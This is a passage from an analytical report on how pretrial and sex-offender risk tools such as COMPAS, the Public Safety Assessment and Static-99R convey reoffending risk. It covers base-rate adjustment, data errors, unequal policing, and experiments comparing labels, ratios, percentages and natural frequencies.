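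Pollanen answers this worry by considering two cases. If detained people are far more dangerous than released people, judges must already be good at spotting dangerous people without a tool. If the two groups are not so different, the released group is a fair guide to the detained group. Fulton County fits the second case better, at least by the scores, since 65 percent of the people it detained had one of the two lowest violence scores. The scores had not influenced those decisions, because the county wasn't using the tool at the time.

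Once judges use a tool, checking it becomes harder. If they detain the most dangerous people among those with high scores, the high scorers they release will be the safer ones, and the scores will seem to have exaggerated the risk. Greiner and colleagues point out that a good tool in the hands of good judges can therefore look like a poor one. They knew of no established statistical method for solving this problem.

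### Which decision the risk assumes

A probability of rearrest also depends on what the official does next. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) observes that a risk score predicts what will happen under one baseline decision, such as release without bail, but that people often read a high score as a recommendation to intervene. The paper divides defendants into four groups by what would happen under each decision.

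| Group | If released without bail | If the judge sets cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No rearrest | No rearrest |
| Preventable | Rearrest | No rearrest |
| Backlash | No rearrest | Rearrest |
| Hopeless | Rearrest | Rearrest |

A 20 percent risk of rearrest on release combines the preventable group, whose rearrests cash bail could stop, with the hopeless group, who would be rearrested either way. The score is 20 percent whether bail could stop all of those rearrests or none of them. It would also be 20 percent if bail caused rearrests among the other 80 percent, which might happen if, for example, someone lost a job while in jail.

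Comparing rearrest rates after each decision doesn't show whether the decision affected them. Imai and colleagues ran a trial in four Utah counties in which judges' files included the Public Safety Assessment in some cases but not in others. In cases where the file lacked the assessment but the tool would have recommended release without bail, 9.8 percent of the people judges released without bail had a new arrest or citation within two years, compared with 14.0 percent of those given cash bail. Bail may have raised the rate, or judges may have set bail for people who were riskier in ways the tool missed.

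A triage score would estimate the chance of each outcome under each decision. This requires researchers to see everything relevant that the judge saw. That is plausible in Utah, where judges decided from paper files that the researchers obtained, but much less so where judges hold live hearings. The paper develops the framework but does not build a score for any court. A simpler improvement, already possible, is to print the assumed decision beside the number, as in "if released with no conditions."

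The data must match that wording. Setchi and colleagues note that the riskiest people in their study were already getting more supervision or support. The measured rates include any effect of that help, so they can't be read as the rates without it.

### When law or practice changes

A base rate can become wrong within a few years of being measured. The US arrest rate reported by Hamilton and colleagues fell from 6.15 percent of the population in 2000 to 4.12 percent in 2019, and then to 3.05 percent in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted policing. In California, which set out to reduce imprisonment, the share of residents admitted to prison each year fell by nearly 80 percent between 2008 and 2012. A tool built there in 2008 to predict a return to prison could soon have given percentages several times too high, even if no one's behavior had changed.

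Adopting a risk tool can be part of a change that makes older base rates wrong. Lucas County, Ohio, introduced the Public Safety Assessment in 2015 along with other reforms. According to the summary by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the share of released people with a new arrest fell from 20 to 15 percent, and the share who missed court fell from 30 to 24 percent. The study can't show how much of these declines the tool caused. After the reforms, a judge who relied on the pre-reform percentages would, on average, have overestimated the risk of a new arrest by a third.

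### Moving a probability to a new base rate

If the base rate changes but the flag is as strong as before, Bayes' rule gives the new probability. Multiply the old odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old ones. With π₁ as the old base rate and π₂ as the new one:

new odds = old odds × [π₂/(1 − π₂)] ÷ [π₁/(1 − π₁)]

Pollanen applies this to the COMPAS violence flag in Broward County. Among 4,743 defendants, 17.3 percent had a new violent offense, and so did 47 percent of those flagged as high risk. To find out what the flag would mean at a base rate of 3 percent:

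1. The old odds for a flagged person are 0.47/0.53, or 0.887.
2. The old base-rate odds are 0.173/0.827, or 0.209.
3. The new base-rate odds are 0.03/0.97, or 0.031.
4. The new odds are 0.887 × 0.031 ÷ 0.209, or about 0.13, which is a probability of about 12 percent.

So a flag that was right almost half the time in one dataset would be right about one time in eight in a court where violence is rarer. At a base rate of 5 percent, it would be right 18 percent of the time. (ProPublica's figure for violence in Broward County was only 20 percent, because its reporters used a lower cutoff and a larger sample.)

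The calculation assumes that the likelihood ratio stays at 4.3. Pollanen says that the 17.3 percent covers a broader event than arrest for a violent felony before trial, so replacing it with 3 percent changes the event being predicted as well as its frequency. COMPAS might be better or worse at predicting the narrower event, and the Broward County data don't show which.

The 17.3 percent is also affected by a mistake in how ProPublica built its two-year files, which Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. The reporters excluded people screened too recently to have been followed for two years, but only if those people had not reoffended. The file on general reoffending therefore contained 998 too many reoffenders, which raised the two-year rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. Using the corrected rate in the formula lowers the share of warnings about crime in general that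 were correct from ProPublica's 61 percent to about 52 percent.

The violence file has the same error, so the 17.3 and 47 percent figures are both probably too high. The 12 percent figure is much more reliable, because it depends only on the likelihood ratio and the new base rate. The likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, and Barenstein shows that for general reoffending the error has little effect on sensitivity and none on the false positive rate.

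### Why relative risks travel better

The same score can correspond to quite different rearrest rates in different places. People with the lowest Public Safety Assessment score for any new arrest were arrested again 13 percent of the time in Fulton County, 9 percent in New Jersey and 4 percent in McLean County. For the highest score, the rates were 52, 53 and 30 percent.

The relative difference in risk between scores varies less across counties than the base rate does, at least for violence. The base rate for violent arrest in Pierce County is twice that in Thurston County, but each extra point on the violence scale was associated with a similar increase in the likelihood of a violent arrest: 56 percent in Pierce County, 61 percent in Thurston County and 63 percent in Fulton County. In both Harris and McLean counties, people with the violence flag were arrested for violence at about three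 times the rate of people without it. The increases per point are less consistent for any new arrest, at 31, 50 and 51 percent.

A county with poor arrest records, a short pretrial period or a narrow definition of violence will record fewer events at every score. If the reduction is similar across scores, comparisons between them will hardly change, but the absolute risk recorded for each score will be lower.

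A county that borrows a tool from elsewhere can be fairly confident that people with high scores are riskier than people with low ones, but the percentages that came with the tool may be wrong by a factor of two or three. This is the best argument for telling officials a relative risk. A judge deciding on detention still needs the absolute risk, though, so it is better to correct the percentages.

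Using the formula to adjust Fulton County's rates of any new arrest to McLean County's base rate removes more than half of the error, but not all of it. For the lowest score, the adjustment lowers the rate from 13 percent to 8 percent, but McLean's true rate was 4 percent. For the highest score, it lowers the rate from 52 percent to 38 percent, but the true rate was 30 percent. The remaining error is there because the counties differ in more than their base rates.

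Only a local validation study, which compares a tool's scores with what happened to people in the same place, can correct the remaining error, and it needs many cases. Fulton County released 20,209 people, but only seven had the highest violence score, and two of them had a new violent arrest. With so few people, the resulting 29 percent is a very unreliable estimate of the risk for the next person with that score. A small county could measure its overall base rate fairly well, since that uses every case, and then use the formula to adjust the rates found for each score in a larger sample.

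### Unequal policing

Pollanen argues that heavier policing also limits how precise a tool can be for people who are policed more. Pollanen considers a simplified tool that counts recorded markers, such as past arrests and missed court dates, and flags anyone with enough of them. The tool is applied to two groups with the same rate of future violence. People who will be violent have equally many markers in both groups, but people who won't be violent have more markers in the heavily policed group.

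The tool then flags the same share of violent people in each group but a larger share of harmless people in the heavily policed one. Its likelihood ratio and precision are both lower in that group. Pollanen proves that the gap in false positive rates grows exponentially as the tool counts more markers.

In Pollanen's numerical example, each of ten markers is present in 15 percent of harmless people in one group and 35 percent of harmless people in a second, heavily policed group. The tool flags 62.4 percent of violent people in each group, but it also flags 1.1 percent of harmless people in the first group and 14.8 percent in the second. At a base rate of 3 percent, 64 percent of the people flagged in the first group are violent, compared with 11 percent in the second. If violent people in the heavily policed group also have somewhat more markers, the ratio between those two percentages falls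 from about six to five.

The direction of the effect follows from the assumptions, but its size in this example isn't realistic. The example's tool has a likelihood ratio of 57 in the less policed group, while Pollanen's own estimate for real tools is 2 to 6. Real tools start with much lower precision, so it can't fall as far.

The supporting evidence from COMPAS is limited too. Black defendants in Broward County had on average 1.8 times as many risk factors as white defendants, and their false positive rate for violence was 2.9 times as high (14.2 against 4.9 percent). This fits the theory, but a higher false positive rate doesn't prove that a flag is weaker evidence for Black defendants, because the tool may also flag a larger share of those who are violent. Pollanen presents the comparison as an illustration and doesn't claim it isolates the effect of policing.

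The assumption of equal base rates is the hardest to test. In Fulton County, police arrested 7.9 percent of released people of color for a violent offense and 4.8 percent of released white people. DeMichele and colleagues found that people with the same score had similar arrest rates regardless of race, and took this as a sign that the tool isn't biased. Their finding is consistent with Pollanen, because when one group has a higher base rate, the same score can lead to the same probability only if it is weaker evidence in that group. With Fulton County's base rates, the score's likelihood ratio would have to be about 40 percent lower for people of color than for white people.

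Heavier policing could produce that pattern by both adding to people's records and making a new arrest more likely. A real difference in violence could also produce it. DeMichele and colleagues say they can't tell why the base rates differ. Finding out would take a measure of violence that doesn't depend on whom the police arrest, and neither the Fulton County nor the Broward County data contain one.

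## What ranks, labels and ratios leave out

Suppose a county has measured its base rate well and knows that 11 percent of the people its tool flags will be rearrested for a violent offense. The judge may still never see that number, because most tools turn the probability into a rank, a label or a ratio, and the judge can't work back from those to the 11 percent.

Static-99R, a scale for men charged with or convicted of a sexual offense, is a useful example of what ranks, labels and ratios leave out, because its developers publish the same result in every form. These figures come from the workbook by Helmus and colleagues.

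| Score | New sexual charge or conviction within 5 years | Percentile | Risk relative to the median score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 32nd | 0.72 times | Average |
| 2 | 4.6% | 48th | 1 | Average |
| 3 | 6.5% | 66th | 1.39 times | Average |
| 5 | 12.8% | 89th | 2.70 times | Above average |
| 6 | 17.6% | 94th | 3.77 times | Well above average |
| 8 | 31.0% | 99th | 7.32 times (8 and higher) | Well above average |
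| 10 | 48.7% | Above 99th | 7.32 times (8 and higher) | Well above average |

A percentile shows how a man ranks against other men, but not how much their risks differ. Going from a score of 2 to a score of 3 moves a man up 17 percentile points and adds about 2 percentage points of risk. Going from 6 to 8 moves him up only 5 percentile points but adds 13 percentage points of risk. Anyone who mistakes the percentile for a probability would think a man at the 66th percentile has a 66 percent chance of a new charge or conviction within five years, when his chance is 6.5 percent.

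Score bands are percentiles grouped into wider ranges. A further drawback for a judge is that the top band is never empty. If everyone's risk fell by half and the developer ranked people again, a tenth of them would still be in the top tenth.

A label also hides how the people who share it rank against each other. "Well above average" covers both men with a 17.6 percent risk and men with a 48.7 percent risk. A reader who sees only the label can't tell where someone set its cutoff or why.

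### One flag, two descriptions

A ratio shows how many times higher one person's risk is than another's, but not how high either risk is. In the 1,000-person example, 11 percent of flagged people and 2 percent of unflagged people are rearrested for violence. A prosecutor can correctly tell the judge that flagged people are "over five times as likely as unflagged people" to have a violent rearrest, and a defense lawyer can answer, also correctly, that "89 in 100 will not be rearrested" for violence.

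The size of a ratio depends on the comparison group. The flagged group has 3.7 times the risk when compared with all 1,000 people instead of the unflagged ones. On Static-99R, a man who scores 6 has 3.77 times the risk of a man with the median score, but about 20 times the risk of a man with the lowest score.

Ratios also barely change when an event becomes rarer. Suppose only 3 in 1,000 people had a violent rearrest instead of 30, and the tool had the same sensitivity and false positive rate. About 1.2 percent of flagged people would then have a violent rearrest, compared with 0.2 percent of the others. The prosecutor could now say that flagged people were "nearly six times as likely" to have a violent rearrest, although about 99 of every 100 would have none.

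The defense lawyer's statement is incomplete too. A judge who hears only that 89 in 100 flagged people will not be rearrested can't tell whether the flag means anything without knowing that the figure for unflagged people is 98 in 100. "11 in 100 with this flag, 2 in 100 without it" gives the judge both the risk and the comparison, and is hardly longer than either lawyer's version.

### What professionals take a label to mean

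A judge who gets only a label has to guess the probability behind it. McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023), in *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, asked 309 people who work in US juvenile courts to estimate that probability. Of these, 79 percent were probation officers and 15 percent were judges or magistrates. Each read about Michael, a 15-year-old with a first arrest, for simple assault, whose risk level was low, moderate, high or very high. They estimated the chance that he would commit another crime within a year. Later they gave estimates for a generic youth at each risk level, for any crime and for a violent one.

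| Label | Michael, any crime: average guess | Lowest and highest guess | Generic youth, any crime | Generic youth, violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17% | 0 to 50% | 18% | 11% |
| Moderate | 37% | 5 to 80% | 37% | 25% |
| High | 51% | 0 to 81% | 61% | 43% |
| Very high | 55% | 30 to 91% | 73% | 57% |

The average estimates rose with the label, so participants understood the order of the labels. But some thought a "low risk" Michael had an even chance of committing another crime, and at least one put the chance for a "high risk" Michael at zero. One or two odd answers can produce extremes like these, so the standard deviation is a better measure of how much people disagreed. It was 12 percentage points for "low" and 20 for "high," so guesses of 31 and 71 percent for "high" would both be unremarkable.

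The correct estimates are unknown because, as McPhee and colleagues point out, no published research gives the probability of reoffending for youths at each risk level. But the estimates for violence were almost certainly too high. For a high-risk youth, the average guess for a violent crime was about 70 percent as large as the guess for any crime, yet violent crimes make up less than a third of youth arrests. Among the adults released in Fulton County, the rate of violent rearrest was about 30 percent of the rate for any rearrest.

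The officer who writes a report and the judge who reads it may also attach different numbers to the same word. On average, probation staff estimated a high-risk youth's chance of violent reoffending at 44 percent, and judges estimated it at 38 percent. Thirty-three participants said that reports in their area gave a percentage chance of reoffending, but 18 of them worked in states whose tools have no such figures. McPhee and colleagues suspect that some had mistaken a percentile for a probability.

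It is less clear how much these guesses affect what happens to a child. In the second half of the story, Michael breaks his probation by testing positive for marijuana. His risk label had no significant direct effect on whether participants would revoke his probation and place him in a facility, which most thought unlikely. But participants who had guessed a higher chance of reoffending were more willing to do so. A guess ten points higher was associated with a stated likelihood of placement about two points higher. This correlation doesn't show that the guesses caused the decisions, since a punitive officer might both guess high and favor placement.

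McPhee and colleagues excluded another 221 people, about four in ten of those who took part, for failing at least one question about Michael's age, race, gender or risk level. Of these, 123 failed the question about risk level. The published averages therefore describe the more careful readers. Because people who had read "very high" failed or skipped the risk level question more often than the rest, the groups that remained were also no longer quite random. Perhaps a judge deciding a real child's case would read more carefully than unpaid volunteers taking an online survey.

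### Labels and ratios against percentages

Several experiments with jurors have tested whether a percentage works better than a label, which McPhee and colleagues didn't test. Most of the experiments concern civil commitment, in which a US court can confine someone indefinitely after a prison sentence for a sexual offense if it finds that he is likely to commit another. A jury decides most of these cases.

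In 2014 Jorge Varela and four colleagues gave 211 people who had reported for jury duty a description of a sexual offender and his Static-99R result. Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk* reproduces the wording. Each participant read about a score of either 1 or 6, in only one format.

| Format | Score of 1 | Score of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Low" risk category | "High" risk category |
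| Ratio | "Three fourths the recidivism rate of the typical sex offender" | "2.91 times the recidivism rate of the typical sex offender" |
| Percentage | 9.4% of men with this score rearrested for a sexual offense within five years | 31.2% |

Participants rated how likely the man was to reoffend, how dangerous he was and how much they supported the strictest supervision, each on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers combined the three answers into one score, according to Palo Alto University's *Juror Ratings of Risk Appear Dependent Upon Communication Format in Static-99R Reports*. People who read a label rated the high scorer as significantly riskier than the low scorer. The difference was small among people who read a ratio and almost zero among those who read a percentage. For the high scorer, ratings were about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher with the label than with the percentage.

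The experiment shows that the percentages failed to convey a threefold difference in risk. One reason may be that each participant saw a single number and had no way of knowing whether 31.2 percent was a lot for such a man, a comparison that the word "high" implies. The experiment can't show whether "high" alarmed people too much or "31.2 percent" alarmed them too little, because a rating from 1 to 6 has no correct value.

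Strong expectations probably mattered too. Across all the formats, 95 percent of participants thought the man would commit a new sexual offense within five years. People who read about a low score tended to call the result unimportant and hard to understand, especially if it came as a label or a ratio. The ratio worked worst for the low score. Almost 80 percent of those who read that the man's rate was three-fourths of the typical rate said he was more likely than other offenders to reoffend.

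Krauss, Cook and Klapatch (2018), in *Risk assessment communication difficulties*, asked mock jurors for a verdict in a simulated commitment hearing. The study used four levels of risk based on Static-99R, which the expert gave as either a label or a number. Higher risk led to more votes for commitment when the expert used labels, but made no reliable difference when the expert used numbers.

This complicates the case for replacing labels with percentages. An accurate percentage does a low-risk man little good if jurors are as ready to commit him as they are to commit a high-risk man. But the labels changed verdicts because jurors reacted to the words, not because they understood the risk. Participants overestimated reoffending in general, and most of all when a label described a higher risk. They also seemed to reduce the four levels to two, "low" and "high."

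Jurors' thresholds may explain part of the result, because a higher percentage can't change the verdict if almost any percentage is enough for a juror. In *How Likely Is “Likely To Reoffend” in Sex Offender Civil Commitment Trials?*, Knighton, Murrie and colleagues surveyed people who had just served on real commitment juries and found that 81.7 percent counted a 15 percent chance as "likely."

### When a number does help

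Percentages seem to work better when researchers ask people to estimate the risk itself, because those estimates can be checked. In *Communicating violence risk during testimony* (Batastini, Vitacco and colleagues, 2019), 155 former jurors listened to an expert describe a defendant's risk of violence. Some heard only that he was a "medium risk," and some heard only what treatment and supervision he needed. Others heard a percentage, either alone or with the label and the treatment plan. The groups that heard no percentage severely overestimated his risk.

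Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* found that adding a label and a treatment plan to the percentage did no harm. Some participants also got a bar chart and a medical example explaining base rates, but their estimates were no different. The numerical testimony already included a basic mention of how common violent reoffending is, so this comparison tested the effect of extra explanation, not the effect of the base rate itself.

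The percentage helped only for the seven- and ten-year periods the expert had given. When participants judged the defendant's risk without those time limits, they overestimated it whichever format they had heard. A court that wants a juror or judge to use a percentage for a two-month pretrial period should therefore supply one that covers about two months.

*Does the Format of the Message Affect What Is Heard?* (Batastini, Hoeffner and colleagues, 2019), an earlier experiment, tested 103 former jurors in a similar way, with less encouraging results. Those who heard numbers gave the lowest estimates, but every group overestimated the risk. The expert put the risk of violence at 17 percent within seven years and 31 percent within ten, while the groups' estimates ranged from about 40 to 62 percent.

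*‘He seems odd’* (2021), an experiment with 427 online participants, shows how much a number can change the estimate of someone who starts from a wrong belief. Before reading about the case, participants thought on average that 66 percent of people convicted of a sexual offense would commit another. After reading about one man, they put his risk at about 48 percent. They then saw his Static-99R result, which was "medium risk" with a five-year rate of 7.0 to 8.8 percent. Their average estimate fell sharply, to 25.6 percent, but was still about three times too high.

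Much of the remaining error came from around a quarter of participants, whose final estimates were far above the median, so the typical participant ended up closer to the truth than the average suggests. The Static-99R result also weakened the effect of irrelevant details. Half the participants had read that the man was a bank manager who volunteered at a homeless shelter, and half that he was a janitor whom a neighbor found odd. Before seeing the result, participants rated the janitor's risk 14 points higher. Afterwards the gap was under 5 points and no longer statistically significant. Since everyone saw the label and the percentage together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

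Better estimates may not lead to different decisions. In the study of 155 former jurors, the format changed their estimates of the risk, but not the sentence they chose or their willingness to release the defendant. Batastini and colleagues used a serious crime, which may have outweighed everything else. All these experiments used jurors or online volunteers whose decisions had no real effect, while judges, who see many such cases, make most pretrial decisions.

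The experiments support printing the percentage, but not alone. Labels and ratios raise people's estimates of risk, and a bare percentage can leave people unable to tell a high risk from a low one. Helmus and colleagues similarly conclude in their review of the research that people probably distinguish best between individuals when they see the percentile, ratio, label and percentage together. Whether "11 in 100" works better than "11 percent," or a success rate better than a failure rate, is a separate question.

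### Why developers still like relative scales

The strongest reason to use ranks and ratios is that they vary less than absolute rates when a tool moves to a new place, as they did for violence with the Public Safety Assessment. The evidence for Static-99R covers many more samples. *Absolute recidivism rates predicted by Static-99R and Static-2002R* (Helmus, Hanson and colleagues, 2012) combined 23 samples totalling 8,106 men. It found that the tool ranked men with remarkably consistent accuracy across samples, while the reoffending rate for the same score varied widely. *Quantifying the Relative Risk of Sex Offenders* used eight samples from Canada, the UK and Western Europe and found that each extra point multiplied the odds of reoffending by about 1.4.

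A ratio can also stay nearly the same when an update changes the rates behind it. According to Palo Alto University's *Can evaluators be confident in the relative-risk differences implied by Static-99R scores?*, the five-year rate for a score of 6 was 20.5 percent in the 2016 tables and 17.6 percent in the next edition. The rate for a score of 2, the median, fell from 5.6 to 4.6 percent. A report that gave only the percentage for a score of 6 would have been out of date, but the ratio between the two scores hardly changed, from 3.7 to 3.8.

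Even so, ratios don't hold for every group. In the workbook's tables for men whom officials had already identified as high in risk or need, a score of 6 means a 25.7 percent risk within five years and a score of 2 means 11.3 percent, a ratio of only 2.3. An evaluator who multiplied 11.3 percent by 3.77, the ratio from ordinary cases, would report a risk of 43 percent for a score of 6 instead of 25.7 percent. *Quantifying the Relative Risk of Sex Offenders* recommends using ratios to communicate risk, but says evaluators should present them with base rates to avoid misinterpretation.

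Relative scales are also useful for rationing services. If a prison system has intensive treatment places for a tenth of its prisoners, it can define a risk level as the top tenth of scores. A child welfare agency that can't investigate every family can use the 1-to-20 scores in a similar way to choose which ones to investigate. This reason for using a relative scale doesn't apply to detention decisions, because a court doesn't have a set number of people to detain.

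### Giving labels a fixed meaning

Labels might do less damage if everyone meant the same thing by them. The Justice Center of the US Council of State Governments has tried to standardize them with five levels that any tool can use. *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* (Hogan and Olver, 2021) lists the chance of any new offense within two years that defines each level.

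| Level | Reoffending within two years |
|---|---|
| I | Under 5% |
| II | 5 to 30% |
| III | 30 to 49% |
| IV | 50 to 84% |
| V | 85% or more |

Each level also comes with a description of the likely problems of people at that level and of how much supervision and treatment would help them. The suggested amount of treatment for Level III, for example, is 100 to 200 hours.

*Improving Our Risk Communication* (Blais, Babchishin and Hanson, 2021) argues for standard risk levels. Practitioners and decision makers overwhelmingly prefer words such as "low" and "high," so it makes sense to tie those words to something measurable. Tools also disagree with one another. In one study the paper cites, researchers scored 468 men on five tools for sexual reoffending, and fewer than 5 percent ranked high on all five or low on all five. The standard levels have helped a little, since Static-99R and its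 sister tool Static-2002R now put the same man in the same category more often than they did under their old labels.

Blais and colleagues then fitted the levels to BARR-2002R, a short scale that predicts any new offense by men with a history of sexual offending. They worked outward from the middle:

1. They took the two-year reoffending rate of a typical man under community supervision in Ontario, 21.6 percent, and found the score with the closest rate. This was a score of 4, at 21.2 percent.
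2. They widened that middle level by about a point in each direction to allow for scoring errors.
3. They spaced the neighboring levels so that moving down one would be about as large a change as an average treatment program achieves.
4. They gave Level I to scores with an expected rate under 5 percent.

No score qualified for Level V, because even the highest had a predicted rate of only 54 percent. A more serious problem is in the middle of the scale, where a score of 4, with a rate of 21 percent, falls in Level III on BARR-2002R but would fall in Level II under the Justice Center's original definition. Blais and colleagues chose the Ontario rate so that "average" would mean average for people in the justice system. This choice is sensible, but it gives Level III a different probability from the one in the original table.

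The gap is much wider on Static-99R. Almost nobody has an 85 percent chance of committing another sexual offense, so the developers dropped Level V and split Level IV in two. They built Level III around the middle half of the men. A man at that level has a 3.2 to 6.5 percent chance of a new charge or conviction for a sexual offense within five years. A judge who had learned from the original table that Level III means 30 to 49 percent within two years would overestimate that man's risk more than fourfold.

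Two tools that predict the same event can assign the same person different risk levels. Hogan and Olver compared Static-99R, which relies on a man's age and record, with the part of another tool, the VRS-SO, that rates problems treatment could change. Among 1,404 men in prison treatment programs, the two gave the same level in 35 percent of cases and were at least two levels apart in 18 percent. Agreement was harder to reach because the tools measure different things, but the levels are meant to let officials describe people consistently whichever tool they use.

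New labels can also change how an official treats someone whose score hasn't changed. Hogan and Olver describe an outpatient program for sexual violence that applied the five levels to its past assessments. With the same scores, 45 percent of the people assessed moved from the lowest of five earlier categories to Level III. Probation officers had requested many of these assessments to help decide whether to require treatment, tighten supervision or add restrictions.

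Helmus and colleagues encourage evaluators to write "Level I" instead of or alongside "very low risk," because everyday words bring biases and emotional reactions. A numeral is less alarming than "well above average," but it means even less to a judge who doesn't know what the levels mean. For a man who scores 6 on Static-99R, a report could give "Level IVb" followed by "about 18 in 100 such men have a new charge or conviction for a sexual offense within five years, compared with about 5 in 100 men with the median score."

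## Whether percentages and frequencies work better

An agency that decides to print the absolute risk still has to choose the wording. In the 1,000-person example, 12 of the 109 people with a violence flag have a violent rearrest. A report could put that to a judge in any of these ways:

| Format | What the judge would see |
|---|---|
| Percentage | 11% of people with this flag have a violent rearrest |
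| Simple frequency | 11 of every 100 people with this flag have a violent rearrest |
| 1 in X | 1 in 9 people with this flag has a violent rearrest |
| Success rate | 89% of people with this flag have no violent rearrest |
| Range | Between 6% and 18% of people with this flag have a violent rearrest |
| Icon array | A grid of 100 small figures, 11 of them colored |
| Natural frequencies | Of 1,000 people released, 109 have the flag, and 12 of those 109 have a violent rearrest. Of the 891 without the flag, 18 do |

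The range is a 95 percent confidence interval, meaning roughly the span of true rates that would fit a count of 12 in 109.

All the written versions name the group. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, recommends "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes," or the same sentence with "10%." It advises against "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%," because readers can't tell what the 10 percent is a share of. "A 10 percent chance of violence" in a court report has the same fault and also leaves out the time period.

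### One risk or the full count

A phrase such as "11 of every 100 people with this flag" gives a single risk. A natural-frequency breakdown starts with everyone the court released and follows them through the flag to the outcome, so it also shows the base rate, the false alarms and the people the tool missed. Writers often call both formats "natural frequencies." *Beyond Fracture Probability*, an article on explaining the risk of broken bones, uses the term for statements of the form "X out of 100 people like you." Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, keep it for the full breakdown, because the distinction clears up apparent conflicts between findings.

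The breakdown makes Bayes' rule easier to apply. Suppose a judge hears that 3 percent of released people have a violent rearrest, and that the tool flags 40 percent of them and 10 percent of everyone else. The chance for a flagged person is then:

(3% × 40%) ÷ (3% × 40% + 97% × 10%) = 11%

A judge who has the counts needs only this:

12 ÷ (12 + 97) = 11%

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995) that the calculation is simpler with counts than with percentages, and that counts match how people and animals pick up information, one case at a time.

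Many experiments have found that people solve Bayesian reasoning problems more often with natural frequencies than with probabilities, although most people still get the answer wrong. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis in which 24 percent of participants solved these problems with natural frequencies and 4 percent with probabilities. Their own experiment examined why three-quarters fail even with natural frequencies. Many participants had turned the frequencies back into percentages and then failed at the harder calculation.

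Professionals and students in demanding subjects do better, but the pattern is similar. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) used harder problems, such as tests with more than two possible results, which are closer to a score from 1 to 6 than to a flag. Medical students got 45 percent right with natural frequencies and 7 percent with probabilities. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, where one task concerned tax audits, the figures for managers were 39 and 20 percent. According to the review article *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, natural frequencies also help judges and attorneys understand what a DNA match means.

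In the same article, 21 percent of 160 gynecologists could work out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram had breast cancer. After training in natural frequencies, 87 percent could. That is a much larger gain than in the other studies, but these doctors had lessons as well as a new format, so the gain can't be attributed to the format alone.

Expert witnesses sometimes prefer odds and likelihood ratios, which make Bayes' rule shortest to write. In a preregistered trial with 329 students, *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, 36 percent correctly worked out the positive predictive value from natural frequencies and 22 percent from odds and likelihood ratios. Among the psychology students alone, the difference was not statistically significant. A cybersecurity experiment, *Do Different Mental Models Influence Cybersecurity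 Behavior*, found no benefit of natural frequencies over percentages, with about 15 percent correct in both formats. However, its question was loosely worded, and some people answered "not likely" instead of giving a number.

In all these experiments, participants had to calculate the positive predictive value themselves. Most readers fail that calculation in any format, so an agency that has the counts should do it for the judge and print the 11 percent. The breakdown still helps explain how 89 percent of the people a tool flags can be harmless even though it wrongly flags only a tenth of harmless people. But the experiments scored whether answers were correct, so we can't learn from them whether a judge who understands this would detain fewer people.

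### "20 out of 100" against "20 percent"

The best-known experiments on decisions compare two ways of stating the same risk. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, sent questionnaires to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law, and 409 replied. The clinicians read summaries of patients hospitalized with mental disorders and judged how likely each was to harm someone within six months of discharge. When clinicians received a ready-made risk estimate, they were more likely to keep a patient in the hospital if it was written as "20 out of 100 patients" than as "20% likely."

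"20 out of 100" and "20 percent" describe the same risk, so the wording alone led some clinicians to keep hypothetical patients confined. The experiment can't show which group of clinicians judged better. They may have overreacted to "20 out of 100" or underreacted to "20 percent."

Slovic and colleagues suggested that a frequency calls up frightening images. A clinician who reads "20 out of 100 patients" may picture 20 violent people, while "20 percent" doesn't bring anyone to mind. If so, a vivid description of the violence should have a similar effect. Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues tested this in *Communicating Violence Risk* (2002), a survey of 226 experienced clinical psychologists with an interest in forensic work. Both the frequency and the vivid description made decisions more cautious, but only among psychologists who worked in forensic facilities. This supports the theory only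 partly, because the theory doesn't predict that a psychologist's workplace would matter, and an effect confined to one part of a sample is more likely to be a fluke than one that appears throughout.

Clinicians' estimates also depend on the response format. In the 2000 study, they gave lower probabilities when the answer sheet offered finer distinctions among small numbers, and instruction in judging probabilities didn't remove the effect. An earlier study by Slovic and Monahan, *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, also found that estimates depended on the answer scale, and concluded that people probably don't hold a consistent numerical probability in mind. So when an experiment reports that participants overestimated a risk, part of the reported error may come from the answer scale.

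Medical research on percentages and frequencies has found otherwise. The Making Numbers Meaningful project reviewed experiments published through 2020 on presenting health numbers to patients and other lay readers. One of its papers, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, by Ancker and colleagues, found five sound comparisons of percentages with wording like "10 in 100." None showed a significant difference in how likely people thought the event was. Some studies found percentages easier to read or remember, and others found frequencies easier.

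Whether a frequency is written as "1 in X" seems to matter more than the choice between percentages and frequencies. People tend to see a risk as higher, or worry about it more, when it is written this way. Ancker and colleagues counted 16 findings with this effect and 6 without it. The form also makes risks hard to compare, because a larger X means a smaller risk. A judge can more easily compare "11 in 100" for flagged people with "2 in 100" for the rest than "1 in 9" with "1 in 50."

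The other choice is how many decimals to print. In one large study, people remembered whole-number percentages best and did worse with each added decimal, up to three. In another study, extra digits made a risk seem higher. For a man who scores 6 on Static-99R, 18 percent would therefore be better than 17.6 percent, especially as the underlying rates aren't known to a tenth of a point.

### Pictures of counted figures

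An icon array shows a risk as colored figures in a grid. When it shows only the people who experience the event, readers see the risk as larger than when they read the number. Readers shown all 100 figures saw the risk as smaller in five findings, but other findings showed no difference. A police or court display with 11 red figures and no gray ones for everyone else would therefore exaggerate the risk, even with an accurate caption.

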